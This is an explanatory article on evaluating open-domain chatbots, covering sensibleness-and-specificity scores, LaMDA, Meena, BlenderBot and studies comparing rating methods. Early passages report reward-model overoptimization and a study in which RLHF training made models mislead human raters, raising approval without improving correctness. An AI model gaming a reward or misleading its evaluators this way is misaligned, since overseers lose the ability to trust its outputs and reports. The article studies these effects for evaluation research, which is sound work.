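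Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. They used a large model in place of human raters and trained smaller models to predict its preferences. Then they generated $n$ replies, picked the one that a small model liked best, and checked what the large model thought of it. As $n$ increased, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The researchers describe the curve by

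$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the improvement according to the large model. The distance $d$ measures how far the chosen replies have moved from what the chatbot would normally say, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small judge. The improvement is greatest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond that point further selection makes replies worse.

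LaMDA's selection was probably weak by this standard. If it still drew 16 candidates after fine-tuning, which Thoppilan and colleagues don't say, $d$ would be about 1.4. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 candidates, where $d$ is about 3.2. Training on filtered dialogue moved LaMDA further from its starting point, but towards messages that people had probably written, so it was less likely to learn strange replies that only the judge would rate highly.

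Newer work suggests that more ratings would have improved LaMDA only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and $K$ is the square of Gao and colleagues' $d$. Even when data is the limiting factor, going from 60,000 comparisons to 600,000 would increase the gain by only about 10%. With 16 candidates, $K$ is about 1.8, far below the $\ln M$ of about 11 for 60,000 comparisons, so LaMDA might have gained more from extra candidates than from extra ratings. This is only a rough guide, because LaMDA's raters labelled single replies instead of comparing pairs. Both studies use a model as the final judge, so neither shows how human opinion would change.

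*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers not to rely on a high score from a model trained to judge replies, and to test the final system with held-out human judgments, among other checks. Google's published scores come from people who rated new replies to the MTB openings, while the training ratings came from free conversations. LaMDA's own predictions played no part in the final grading, so it could not raise its score just by exploiting errors in them.

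It is less certain that the raters were new. On Google's blog, Thoppilan and colleagues write that "a different set of human raters" judged the replies, but they don't say whether any of these raters had also labelled the training data. In context, "different" means different from the people who wrote the human replies.

Even new raters would not remove the problem, because they would follow the same instructions and probably share many of the same habits. For example, if LaMDA learned to raise its specificity score just by repeating the topic's name, new raters would reward it as the earlier ones had. Specificity rose the most of any score, by 27 points in the first round of fine-tuning, and the published figures don't show how much of that rise came from more substantive replies.

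*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF (2024)* gives an example of human approval rising without a matching improvement in correctness. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that score well under a reward model, which is itself trained to predict human preferences. RLHF raised human approval of question-answering outputs by 9.4% with one reward model and 6.0% with another, and of programming outputs by 14.3%, but correctness barely improved. People also became more likely to confidently mark wrong answers as correct. The researchers could detect this because their tasks had right answers, but casual chat usually has none, so the same effect in LaMDA's quality scores would be much harder to detect.

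There is some evidence that LaMDA's improvement was real. The first round of fine-tuning used no ratings of whether a known source supported LaMDA's claims, yet the share of its factual replies with such support rose from 57.9% to 67.9%. Raters had to look for a source, so a confident tone alone should not have been enough for a reply to count as supported. But one of the safety rules covers harmful misinformation, which may account for some of the rise.

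Thoppilan and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning made LaMDA more helpful. When the fine-tuned model played Mount Everest, answering questions about the mountain, raters found 65% of its replies helpful, compared with 18% for the version without fine-tuning. When it recommended music, the figures were 57% and 31%. A reply had to be correct to count as helpful, so learning to look up facts probably contributed to the improvement too.

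This evidence makes it unlikely that LaMDA merely learned to get high ratings. Some of the increase in its quality scores may still come from response patterns that raters reward but users don't value.

### Why safety and groundedness are separate scores

A reply can get the highest quality ratings and still be harmful or false. When someone asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the model without fine-tuning answered "Uranium." A rater who took this as a joke might well find it sensible, specific and unexpected. Google therefore asked raters separately whether a reply broke any safety rules, including those on dangerous advice, slurs and harmful misinformation. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of three raters cleared it on every rule.

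When choosing a reply, LaMDA also filters out candidates with low predicted safety scores, however good they are otherwise. If safety were instead a term in the ranking formula, a somewhat dangerous reply could still rank highly if it were interesting enough.

False claims are especially a problem for interestingness, because an invented fact can be more surprising than a true one. In one conversation, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's first draft said she had helped to inspire the painter Joan Miró. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, but Gascoigne did not have her first solo exhibition until the 1970s. Few raters judging sensibleness by common sense alone would know these dates. After searching for a source, LaMDA dropped the claim and instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

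Groundedness, the score for factual support, would also be awkward to average with the others because it has a different denominator. It covers only replies that make claims about the outside world, which excludes replies such as "That's a great idea", and measures the percentage of them that known sources can support. Google also reports informativeness, the percentage of all replies that contain supported information. The finished LaMDA scored 73.2% for groundedness and 62.3% for informativeness. Dividing the second score by the first shows that about 85% of its replies in this test made a factual claim, so about 23% of all its replies made a claim that raters could not fully support.

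Separate scores also made faults easier to find and fix. Thoppilan and colleagues looked through replies with low safety or groundedness, then developed a filter for unsafe replies and a search tool for unsupported claims. Without fine-tuning, increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised groundedness from 45% to 57.9%, but safety only from 84.8% to 88%. After all the fine-tuning, LaMDA still scored below the crowdworkers on both, although it scored above them on interestingness.

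## Do sensibleness and specificity capture what people value in a conversation?

Sensibleness and specificity capture part of what people value. Replies that make sense usually seem human-like, and people tend to find a chatbot more interesting when its replies are more specific. But people can also enjoy talking to a chatbot that doesn't seem very human, and SSA doesn't measure empathy, humour or tact.

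### What the human-likeness check shows

Google's main evidence that SSA measures something important is that it correlates closely with direct judgments of whether replies seemed human-like ($R^2$ = 0.96). Adiwardana and colleagues plot one point for each chatbot and one for people, who score highest on both measures. The test used the fixed openings, so it left out Mitsuku and XiaoIce.

As with perplexity, a wide spread of scores can produce a high $R^2$ even if SSA puts similar chatbots in the wrong order. Suppose the comparison consisted of GenericBot, Cleverbot, DialoGPT, Meena (base) and people, whose SSA scores on the fixed openings were 35%, 44%, 51%, 72% and 82%. Suppose also that their human-likeness scores were identical to these, except that Cleverbot and DialoGPT had swapped places. The squared deviations of the five scores from their mean add up to about 1,539, and each of the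 swapped chatbots is off by 7 points, so the correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{7^2 + 7^2}{2 \times 1539} \approx 0.97, \qquad R^2 \approx 0.94$$

SSA would have ranked two chatbots 7 points apart in the wrong order, and the error would barely affect $R^2$. Google's result is good evidence that SSA can distinguish Meena from GenericBot. Researchers would need to compare several chatbots with similar scores to find out whether it can rank close competitors.

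Even a perfect match would only show that SSA measures how human-like replies are. Whether people enjoy the conversation is a separate question.

### Enjoyable without seeming human

*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) measured both. It tested 28 versions of a small neural chatbot, each with more than 100 crowdworkers. In each six-turn conversation, the speakers took on invented personas and got to know each other, a task from the ConvAI2 competition. Afterwards, the crowdworker answered eight questions, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4, including how much they had enjoyed talking to the other user and whether they thought it was a bot or a human. Pairs of crowdworkers did the same task for comparison.

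The versions differed in how much they repeated themselves, how closely they stuck to the other speaker's last message, how many questions they asked and how specific they were. To control specificity, the researchers rewarded rare words. If $R$ is the number of replies in the training data and $c_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$, the word's rarity is $\log(R/c_w)$, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the chatbot chose its next word, it added this rarity to the word's usual score:

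$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{conversation so far}) + \lambda \times \text{rarity}(w)$$

When someone said they were studying law, the chatbot with $\lambda = 0$ replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With $\lambda = 3$, it also asked how long they had been studying. With $\lambda = 7$, it said "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

The table shows average scores after a statistical adjustment for strict and lenient raters. Each has an uncertainty of about 0.1.

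| Version | Enjoyable | Interesting | Made sense | Seemed human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.35 | 1.71 |
| Less repetition | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| Less repetition, rarer words ($\lambda = 4$) | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.54 | 2.44 |
| Less repetition, more questions | 2.99 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 2.35 |
| People | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.68 | 3.35 |

The version that asked more questions scored almost as high as people on enjoyment, but a full point lower on humanness. In the adjusted scores, it closed 93% of the gap between the standard chatbot and people on enjoyment, and only 39% on humanness. The raw enjoyment scores are somewhat less favorable, at 3.31 for people and 3.07 for the chatbot, which means it closed only 75% of that gap. The gap in humanness is still about a point, so the two qualities clearly differ.

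Some of what people enjoyed was not human-like. The version they enjoyed most asked a question in about 66% of its messages, compared with 29% for people in the training data. See and colleagues note that the task was to get to know someone, and that people might be less patient with constant questions in ordinary life.

Sensibleness does little to predict which of these chatbots people would enjoy. The standard chatbot scored 3.35 for making sense and the most enjoyable one scored 3.47, a difference within the margin of error, but their enjoyment scores were 0.7 apart. Most of that gap in enjoyment came from reducing repetition. SSA might penalize some repetition, because a rater could mark a repeated message as not making sense, but neither of its questions mentions it.

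The evidence for specificity is better. The researchers showed other crowdworkers pairs of conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. The version with $\lambda = 4$ beat an otherwise identical one without the reward for rare words 76% of the time, and a version with $\lambda = 6$ won 84% of the time. The crowdworkers often said they chose the winner because it gave more information. But at $\lambda = 8$, the chatbot often produced gibberish, and enjoyment fell to 2.39. This supports SSA's rule that a reply must make sense before it can count as specific, although using rare words only roughly matches what SSA's raters look for.

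The researchers chose a setting that they thought made the chatbot more responsive, but crowdworkers rated the chatbot a slightly worse listener with that setting, and it made sense less often. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers are less tolerant of slight nonsense than the researchers are, and more tolerant of generic replies. If so, SSA, which weights sensibleness and specificity equally, may give too much credit to a chatbot that takes risks to be specific.

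### XiaoIce and long-term engagement

XiaoIce scored 31%, by far the lowest in Google's comparison, but its developers mainly wanted people to keep coming back, and they thought of human-likeness partly in terms of empathy. Google's volunteers reported that XiaoIce showed empathy, and that even its generic replies had a fun personality. Adiwardana and colleagues offer a possible reason for the low score, citing See and colleagues' finding that a chatbot can be engaging without being very human-like.

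In one of the published chats, for example, XiaoIce answered "No!" to a question about one of its features, and the volunteer asked what it meant. XiaoIce replied, in translation, "What I care about most is whether you're happy." This doesn't answer the question, so a rater could reasonably mark it as not making sense. But the volunteer replied that they were very happy, and then that they were happy to be chatting with XiaoIce.

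Other volunteers liked XiaoIce less. One told it that its answers had nothing to do with what the volunteer was saying, and later that its model was no good. So the low score reflects a real problem that XiaoIce's warmth did not always make up for.

Google's test could not show whether XiaoIce achieved its main aim, because one short conversation is little evidence of whether someone will want to return next month. XiaoIce's developers also told Google that the version on Weibo at the time was limited and likely to give less satisfactory replies. The example therefore shows that SSA can fail to measure whether a chatbot achieves its purpose, though it doesn't prove that people value chatbots with low SSA.

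### BlenderBot against Meena

Three months after Google announced Meena, Facebook released a rival, BlenderBot, and tested it by asking people which chatbot they would rather talk to. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) describe training BlenderBot on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then on much smaller sets of conversations between crowdworkers. The crowdworkers got to know each other, responded to emotional situations, discussed a topic with help from Wikipedia, or combined all three. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) contrasts this with Meena, which had no training aimed at particular conversational skills.

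Google had not released Meena, so Facebook used the transcripts that Google had published. Crowdworkers read one conversation with each chatbot, side by side, and answered two questions:

- "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"
- "Which speaker sounds more human?"

BlenderBot won on both. *LEGOEval* (2021), a paper about software for running such tests, repeated the comparison and reports similar results. *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* (2020) reports a smaller win for another chatbot, which can also discuss images.

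| Source | Meena's opponent | Preferred to Meena for a long conversation | Sounded more human than Meena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roller and colleagues | BlenderBot | 75% | 65% |
| *LEGOEval* | BlenderBot | 72% | 68% |
| *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* | Chatbot that discusses images | 63% | 64% |

BlenderBot's lead was 10 points larger on preference than on humanness in Facebook's original test, but only 4 points larger in the repeat, and the difference disappeared with the other chatbot. These results are weak evidence that BlenderBot's training had made it especially engaging. See and colleagues offer much stronger evidence that engagingness and humanness differ.

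Reusing transcripts saves money and lets developers compare their work with a chatbot they can't run. However, Meena's conversations were with Google volunteers who knew which chatbot they were talking to, and some opened with "Hi Meena!", while BlenderBot's were with crowdworkers. Some volunteers were also playing around. One got Meena to sing along to a pop song, and it ended up shouting that it was a dolphin. A reader who finds this conversation silly may prefer BlenderBot partly because of what the volunteer said. Asking new readers doesn't solve this, because they would still be reading the same Meena conversations.

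BlenderBot's replies also had a minimum length of 20 tokens. Facebook had a version with this minimum and a version without it each talk to itself, and readers preferred the version with the minimum 83% of the time. Some of BlenderBot's lead over Meena may therefore come from longer replies rather than greater empathy or knowledge.

Roller and colleagues object to SSA partly because it is only a proxy for human-likeness, while they asked evaluators about humanness directly. They add that which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation is closer to what developers want to know, which seems right. But they did not measure BlenderBot's SSA, which might also have been higher than Meena's, so their result doesn't show that SSA would have ranked the two chatbots wrongly.

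### One label for many faults

Because sensibleness covers everything from faulty logic to factual errors, a developer can't tell from a drop in the score what went wrong.

Meena's published chats contain several kinds of faults. In one chat, Meena recommended the films *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*, then named Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck as the main characters, though neither is in either film. When the person later said they had seen none of the films it had mentioned, Meena asked which ones they had seen. In another chat, Meena said it was putting off writing a paper, then asked in its next message what the other person's paper was about. A search tool might have corrected the cast, but it would not have helped Meena keep track of who was writing the paper.

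Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that future work could split sensibleness into logical consistency, consistent personality, common sense, relevance and basic factual accuracy. *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* shows why this can be useful. People marked 2.2% of the new chatbot's replies as contradictions, compared with 3.4% of BlenderBot's, but marked almost the same share as unrelated (2.4% and 2.3%). A developer could conclude that any improvement was in consistency, not relevance, which a single sensibleness score would have hidden. The two chatbots had the same average engagingness score, so the reduction in contradictions, if real, did not make people like the new chatbot more.

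### What SSA leaves out

Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that SSA does not cover empathy and suggest measuring it in future, along with humour, deep reasoning, question answering and the ability to discuss knowledge. They also chose not to measure how varied a chatbot's replies are, because the first reply it gives matters most in a conversation.

The lack of an empathy score matters most when someone is upset. In one of Google's tests, a person told Meena that they were quite depressed. Meena offered to talk about it, but the person said that talking would only make it worse and asked to be cheered up. Meena replied, "Sure! What's got you down?" A rater might still accept this as sensible and specific, although the person had just declined to discuss it. Even if the rater rejected it, the label would be the same as for a wrong fact about a film.

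Jokes can fare even worse, because they often depend on saying something false or absurd. In a chat that Google published as a success, Meena said it had heard that cows go to college, and then that one had gone to Harvard to study "Bovine sciences". Asked whether horses go there too, it replied, "Horses go to Hayvard." The pun is good, but a rater who follows the instruction to reject anything factually wrong could mark the messages that set it up as not sensible. Raters can credit wit under LaMDA's interestingness question, but only if they have already accepted the reply as sensible.

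A chatbot with a high SSA could also be thoroughly unpleasant. Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, argue that scores such as SSA are technical and place no social or moral limits on what a chatbot may say. It could be sensible, specific and even helpful while using slurs. They want developers to judge replies by three kinds of appropriateness:

- **Technical and discursive:** whether the reply follows the rules of conversation, such as being relevant.
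- **Social:** whether it suits the situation and the people involved.
- **Moral:** whether it respects moral norms that apply in every situation.

SSA covers some of what Kempt and colleagues call technical-discursive appropriateness, but very little of social or moral appropriateness. Google added a separate safety score for LaMDA. Kempt and colleagues consider this insufficient because people can find ways around safety rules, and because a chatbot that only avoids giving offense may be too bland to be useful. Safety rules could also miss a tactless joke to someone who is grieving.

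This is a good argument against treating SSA as a complete measure of quality, but not against using it alongside other scores.

### Small talk between strangers

Some of the missing qualities may have had little chance to appear in Google's tests, because the crowdworkers could talk to Meena about anything but had no particular reason to talk. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, argue that people depend on common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that both speakers know they share, including why they are talking. A travel agent and a customer both know what their conversation is for, and so do two people chatting at a bus stop. Skantze and Doğruöz compare talking without such a purpose to being connected at random to a stranger without knowing what the conversation is supposed to be about.

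They therefore argue that telling people to talk about anything produces a narrow kind of conversation, an effect they call the open-domain paradox. As evidence, they sorted some of the published Meena chats using a list of 39 kinds of talk that other researchers had drawn up from the diaries of 48 students. The list includes gossip, complaining, breaking bad news, making plans and asking a favour. Almost all of these chats were small talk. The chats between Google volunteers that gave SSA its human benchmark were too, which suggests that the setting was responsible and not just the chatbot.

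Meena's 79% SSA score may mostly show how well it made small talk. People may value different things when they want advice, comfort or help with a decision. Someone planning a trip, for example, may not mind a dull reply if it gives the correct train times.

Common ground also affects what counts as specific. Skantze and Doğruöz point out that a brief word can mean a lot to people who know each other well. If a friend has been waiting weeks for news about a job, "Finally!" may be the right reply. An SSA rater sees only the conversation and might mark the reply as generic. The specificity question may therefore suit conversations between strangers better than those between friends.

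Skantze and Doğruöz accept that scores like SSA give some indication of which chatbots are better. They object mainly to the setting, which researchers could change without changing the questions. For example, researchers could ask people to plan a holiday with the chatbot or complain to it about work, and then rate its replies for sensibleness and specificity as before.

### The case for narrow questions

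Adiwardana and colleagues at Google say they chose sensibleness over human-likeness and relevance because raters agree on it more, and that similar reasoning led them to choose specificity over engagingness and interestingness. Their concern is reasonable, because a score is not much use if it depends heavily on who does the rating.

However, evidence from Facebook suggests that a broad question can work if raters compare two chatbots. When See and colleagues had raters compare chatbots on interestingness, agreement averaged 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance. Meena's raters had an alpha of 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. These figures are not strictly comparable, because See and colleagues discarded unreliable raters and showed people whole conversations. But interestingness is very subjective, and people still agreed about it reasonably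 well. Roller and colleagues also asked raters about preference and humanness, using wording that earlier researchers had tuned for agreement.

The argument from agreement also counts against sensibleness, which is a broad question. Two raters may disagree about whether a reply makes sense because one objects to a factual mistake that the other missed. They might agree more if they answered separate questions about contradictions and facts. That would cost more per reply, but developers would learn more about what to fix. The answers still wouldn't show whether people enjoyed the conversation, so a developer who cares about that should ask them.

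## What do yes/no judgments of single replies miss?

Yes/no labels on single replies don't record how bad a bad reply is, and they can miss faults that build up over several turns. SSA also gives every reply equal weight, so a greeting counts as much as the answer to a difficult question. Studies that compare rating methods support much of this criticism, but one of them found that yes/no labels work well if the questions are narrow.

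### Repetition and other faults that build up

Meena (base) often repeated itself late in free conversations, and Adiwardana and colleagues published two particularly bad examples. In one, Meena replies to four messages in a row by repeating that it would love to go to Japan. The last of those messages is "where else?"

A rater who reads only the question "where else?" and Meena's reply that it wants to go to Japan should mark the reply as sensible and specific. But the reply is a poor one if Meena has already said the same thing four times. Google's raters knew the whole conversation, and they seem to have marked down at least some repetitions, because SSA rose when Google filtered out repetitions along with unsafe replies.

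The penalty is still mild. Meena sends ten messages in the Japan conversation. If a rater rejected the last four and gave the other six full marks, the conversation would score 60%, above Mitsuku's average of 56%, even though most people would probably say the conversation had broken down.

The other example is harder to judge. The person who had told Meena they were depressed asks for a lame joke, and Meena eventually explains that a scarecrow won an award because he was "outstanding in his field". It then reuses the punchline in five more messages, including ones about a chicken and a mouse, even after the person says they don't want any more jokes. But the person also laughs, and calls one of the repeats "borderline creepy but still funny". A rater must answer yes or no for each of these messages, and neither answer describes them very well.

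A rater can point to a message that repeats an earlier one, but some faults don't belong to any particular reply. The Hugging Face chatbot in the ConvAI2 competition annoyed people by asking too many questions, yet each question may have been sensible and specific. If so, a rater judging them one at a time would have no fair reason to reject any of them, and the scores would not reflect the problem.

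Pooling the labels also hides how faults cluster. Suppose two chatbots each have ten conversations of ten replies, and 10% of each chatbot's replies make no sense. One chatbot gives one nonsensical reply in every conversation, while the other gives all ten in a single conversation. If all their other replies are specific, both have an SSA of 90%, although a developer would need to fix very different problems.

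### Small slips and complete nonsense

SSA gives a score of zero to a reply with one wrong date and to a reply that is gibberish. A simple model shows how much information this can lose. Suppose that the quality of replies follows a normal distribution, and that a rater answers yes whenever quality is above some threshold. If a share $p$ of replies pass, the yes/no labels have the following efficiency for detecting a small difference in average quality between two chatbots:

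$$E = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Here $z$ is the threshold, in standard deviations from the mean, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. An efficiency of 1 would mean the labels were as useful as exact quality scores. If half of the replies pass, $E$ is 0.64, so an evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many replies as with exact scores. If 90% pass, $E$ falls to 0.34, and the evaluator needs almost three times as many.

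Yes/no judgments miss differences of degree, but this matters less in practice than it might seem because no rater can score quality exactly. A scale from 1 to 5 preserves some of these differences, but two raters who agree about a reply's quality may still give it different scores. A yes/no question leaves less room for this kind of disagreement, although raters can still set the threshold in different places.

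### Five ways to rate the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues at Facebook tested how well different kinds of human rating could tell similar chatbots apart. Crowdworkers played invented personas and exchanged six messages each with a chatbot, starting with "Hi!" The researchers compared five methods:

- The person chatting marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
- The same person rates the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar qualities at the end.
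- Two chatbots each suggest a reply at every turn. The person chatting picks the better one, and the conversation continues from there.
- A reader compares two finished conversations, each between a person and a different chatbot.
- A reader compares two finished conversations in which each chatbot talks to itself.

Smith and colleagues compared their main chatbot, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, with three closely related models. They expected it to beat all three, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. The table gives BlenderBot's win rates for preference, which the pairwise methods measured by asking which chatbot or reply people would prefer in a long conversation.

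| BlenderBot's opponent | Pairwise, per turn | Pairwise, per conversation | Pairwise, self-chat | Yes/no, per turn | 1–5, per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Version with 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Same size, without fine-tuning on conversations between crowdworkers | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

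For the two methods that rate one chatbot at a time, the researchers repeatedly drew ratings at random and counted how often BlenderBot's were higher. For the two per-turn methods, they left out the opening replies and scored each conversation as a whole. The 93%, for example, is the share of conversations in which people chose BlenderBot's reply more often than its opponent's. When each reply is counted separately, BlenderBot won 80% of the time, still more than with any other method.

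No method was best in all three comparisons. Comparing finished conversations was best at detecting the difference in reply length across the questions about preference, humanness and interestingness. The researchers suggest that longer replies are easy to notice when two conversations are side by side. Rating a conversation from 1 to 5 at the end was slightly better than the other methods at distinguishing the large model from the small one. Choosing between two replies was clearly best at distinguishing the model that had been fine-tuned from the one that hadn't.

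The method most like SSA, a yes/no label on each reply, was not the most sensitive in any of the three comparisons. The people who gave those labels also gave the final ratings from 1 to 5, which separated BlenderBot from its opponent better on all three questions in every comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that the yes/no scale may be part of the reason.

The comparison with the model without fine-tuning is the most relevant to SSA, because that model's replies generally made less sense in context. People often explained their choices with words such as "contradicts", "flows" and "responds". Judging one reply at a time worked very well here when people had another reply to compare it with, which suggests that the weakness was in rating a reply in isolation on a yes/no scale.

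The yes/no labels also showed a difference, with people marking 70% of BlenderBot's replies as engaging, compared with 55% for the model without fine-tuning. But Smith and colleagues found that such percentages depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so they had to test all four chatbots at the same time. Google's repeated tests of Meena were stable to within a point or two, but a developer who compares SSA scores from different months could mistake a change of raters for a change in the chatbot.

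The study has two limits as evidence about SSA. First, Smith and colleagues asked whether replies were engaging, human-like or interesting, not whether they were sensible or specific. Google chose its questions partly because raters agreed on them more, so its labels might be more sensitive. Second, the assumption that BlenderBot should always win is questionable for the smaller model, because an earlier comparison of self-chats found no statistically significant difference between the two. A win rate near 50% might therefore be correct for that pair.

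### Greetings and last impressions

Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that their free conversations may give too much weight to typical beginnings and endings. Smith and colleagues' results show that beginnings can skew a comparison between models. When people compared the first replies of the two sizes of BlenderBot, they preferred the larger model's only 26% of the time, probably because it said "Hi" or "Hello" much less often. Leaving out the first reply raised the larger model's overall win rate from 48% to 52%, which put it ahead of the smaller model, though the difference is small.

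Later replies were more informative. BlenderBot beat the model without fine-tuning in 70% of choices on the first reply and 89% on the sixth. Smith and colleagues also used the yes/no label for each reply to predict the same person's final rating. The labels of later replies generally influenced the prediction more, so people may have remembered the end of the conversation best. If so, Meena's late repetition would have hurt people's overall impression more than it hurt SSA.

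That doesn't necessarily make equal weights wrong. Psychologists have found that the most recent information has a particularly strong effect when people give their judgment immediately, as these crowdworkers did. Someone deciding the next day whether to return to a chatbot might weigh the conversation differently. The study also used only six replies per conversation, so it provides little evidence about long ones.

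Developers could correct for much of this without collecting new labels, because they know which turn each label belongs to. They could leave out greetings, report SSA separately for early and late replies, or count the conversations that contain at least one nonsensical reply. But they can't recover how bad a reply was from a yes/no label.

### Narrower questions

Yes/no labels may have done poorly in the Facebook study because of the scale itself, or because raters had to apply it to something as vague as "interesting". *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) offers evidence that yes/no labels can work well for more specific behaviours. In its method, ABC-Eval, raters check every reply for 16 such behaviours, including contradicting oneself, contradicting the user, inappropriately repeating information, ignoring what the user said and reacting badly to someone's emotions.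 Raters using ABC-Eval would label Meena's later replies about Japan as repetitive, so a developer would know what to fix.

To test the method, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots. The conversations averaged 30 turns, about twice the minimum length in Google's tests. Paid annotators then labelled behaviours in each reply, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, rated whole conversations on the same qualities, and compared pairs of conversations on those qualities.

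Annotators agreed with one another more on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the other ratings. The labels also generally predicted the students' ratings of their own conversations better. Emotional understanding, relevance and consistency were closely related to the students' ratings, and mistakes about common knowledge were among the strongest predictors. Together, the behaviour labels explained more of the variation in quality than any of the three alternatives.

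Finch and colleagues also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly on each rating, at the 5% level. They used 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 pairs of conversations for each pairwise comparison.

| Quality | Yes/no behaviours, per reply | 1–5, per reply | 1–5, per conversation | Pairwise, per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Contradicts itself: 5; repeats itself: 3; contradicts the user: 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
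| Emotional understanding | Lacks empathy: 5; shows empathy: 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge | Gets facts wrong: 6; uses facts correctly: 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance | Goes off topic: 2; ignores the user: 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A label can separate chatbots well without measuring something that matters to users. Labels for factual errors distinguished all six pairs of chatbots, but the labels for knowledge poorly predicted how highly the students rated a conversation. For relevance, the yes/no labels did no better than rating each reply from 1 to 5.

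The low counts for pairwise comparisons seem to conflict with the Facebook results, where comparisons often worked best. Part of the explanation is that Finch and colleagues gave each method the same number of conversations. Labelling 32 conversations yields judgments of about 480 chatbot replies, while comparing 32 pairs yields only 32 choices. But comparisons took a median of 4.4 minutes per conversation, against 15.2 for the final set of behaviour labels, so a researcher could collect more than three times as many in the same time.

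Some of ABC-Eval's advantage may also come from training. Before labelling behaviours, annotators had to practise on three conversations and have their mistakes explained, and those who still made too many mistakes could not continue. Annotators don't seem to have had the same training for the 1–5 ratings and comparisons. Finch and colleagues add that their findings come from only four chatbots and one pool of annotators, so other tests might give different results.

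The study supports asking raters yes/no questions about single replies, as SSA does, but it also strengthens the case for splitting sensibleness into narrower questions.

Finch and colleagues recommend using behaviour labels alongside an overall rating, to find out what went wrong. They describe rating the whole conversation from 1 to 5 as perhaps the most cost-effective and robust way to measure overall quality. Annotators took a median of only 2.8 minutes to rate a whole conversation on all eight qualities.

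Their results also show why a low error rate per reply can be misleading. Contradictions and repetitions appeared in about 5% of the chatbots' replies. If such faults occurred independently, the probability that a conversation with 15 chatbot replies contained at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

or 54%. A score of 95% for avoiding these faults sounds excellent, but it could mean that most conversations have at least one.

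### When the most sensible chatbot isn't the most specific

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, 2022) used yes/no questions based on LaMDA's, and others about whether people wanted to continue. They had 189 crowdworkers discuss everyday social situations with four language models. Three of the models were from OpenAI, which had tuned two of them, TextDavinci and the smaller TextBabbage, to follow instructions. The fourth, Jumbo, was from AI21 Labs.

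In the table, "not off-putting" is the percentage of replies that did not make users want to stop talking to the chatbot. Users answered the last question only once, at the end: whether they would want to talk to the chatbot again.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Not off-putting | Would talk again (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 94% | 83% | 91% | 4.09 |
| Davinci | 89% | 92% | 91% | 3.80 |
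| TextBabbage | 84% | 81% | 88% | 3.35 |
| Jumbo | 86% | 84% | 87% | 3.21 |

TextDavinci made sense most often, but Davinci's replies were more specific. When users judged individual replies, they found the two models equally easy to continue with. At the end, they rated TextDavinci slightly higher, but the gap of 0.29 is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that users remained interested in Davinci because its replies were specific to what they had said.

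SSA might have shown a tie as well. These scores don't follow Google's rule that a nonsensical reply can't count as specific, since Davinci scored higher on specificity than on sensibleness. Applying the rule would put Davinci's SSA between 85% and 89%, and TextDavinci's between 85.5% and 88.5%, depending on how many nonsensical replies users had counted as specific. Similar averages would fit the users' similar willingness to continue, but would hide the two models' different strengths.

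Judging one reply at a time can miss differences between chatbots, as the last two columns show. TextDavinci and TextBabbage differ by only 3 percentage points on off-putting replies, about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. Their final ratings differ by 0.74, about 3.5 times the standard error of that difference. Most of TextBabbage's replies did not put people off, but people were clearly less keen to talk to it again than to TextDavinci.

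Some differences are visible only across several replies. Lee and colleagues gave both OpenAI models the message "I have a cat" and generated five replies from each. TextDavinci asked for the cat's name all five times. Davinci's replies were more varied, though one of them was "This sentence is false." A rater would probably judge TextDavinci's question sensible and specific every time, but a frequent user might get tired of it.

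### Early guesses that spoil later answers

More recent chatbots are much better at producing a plausible reply, but they can still go wrong over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this with 15 language models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split the instructions for tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarising documents into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

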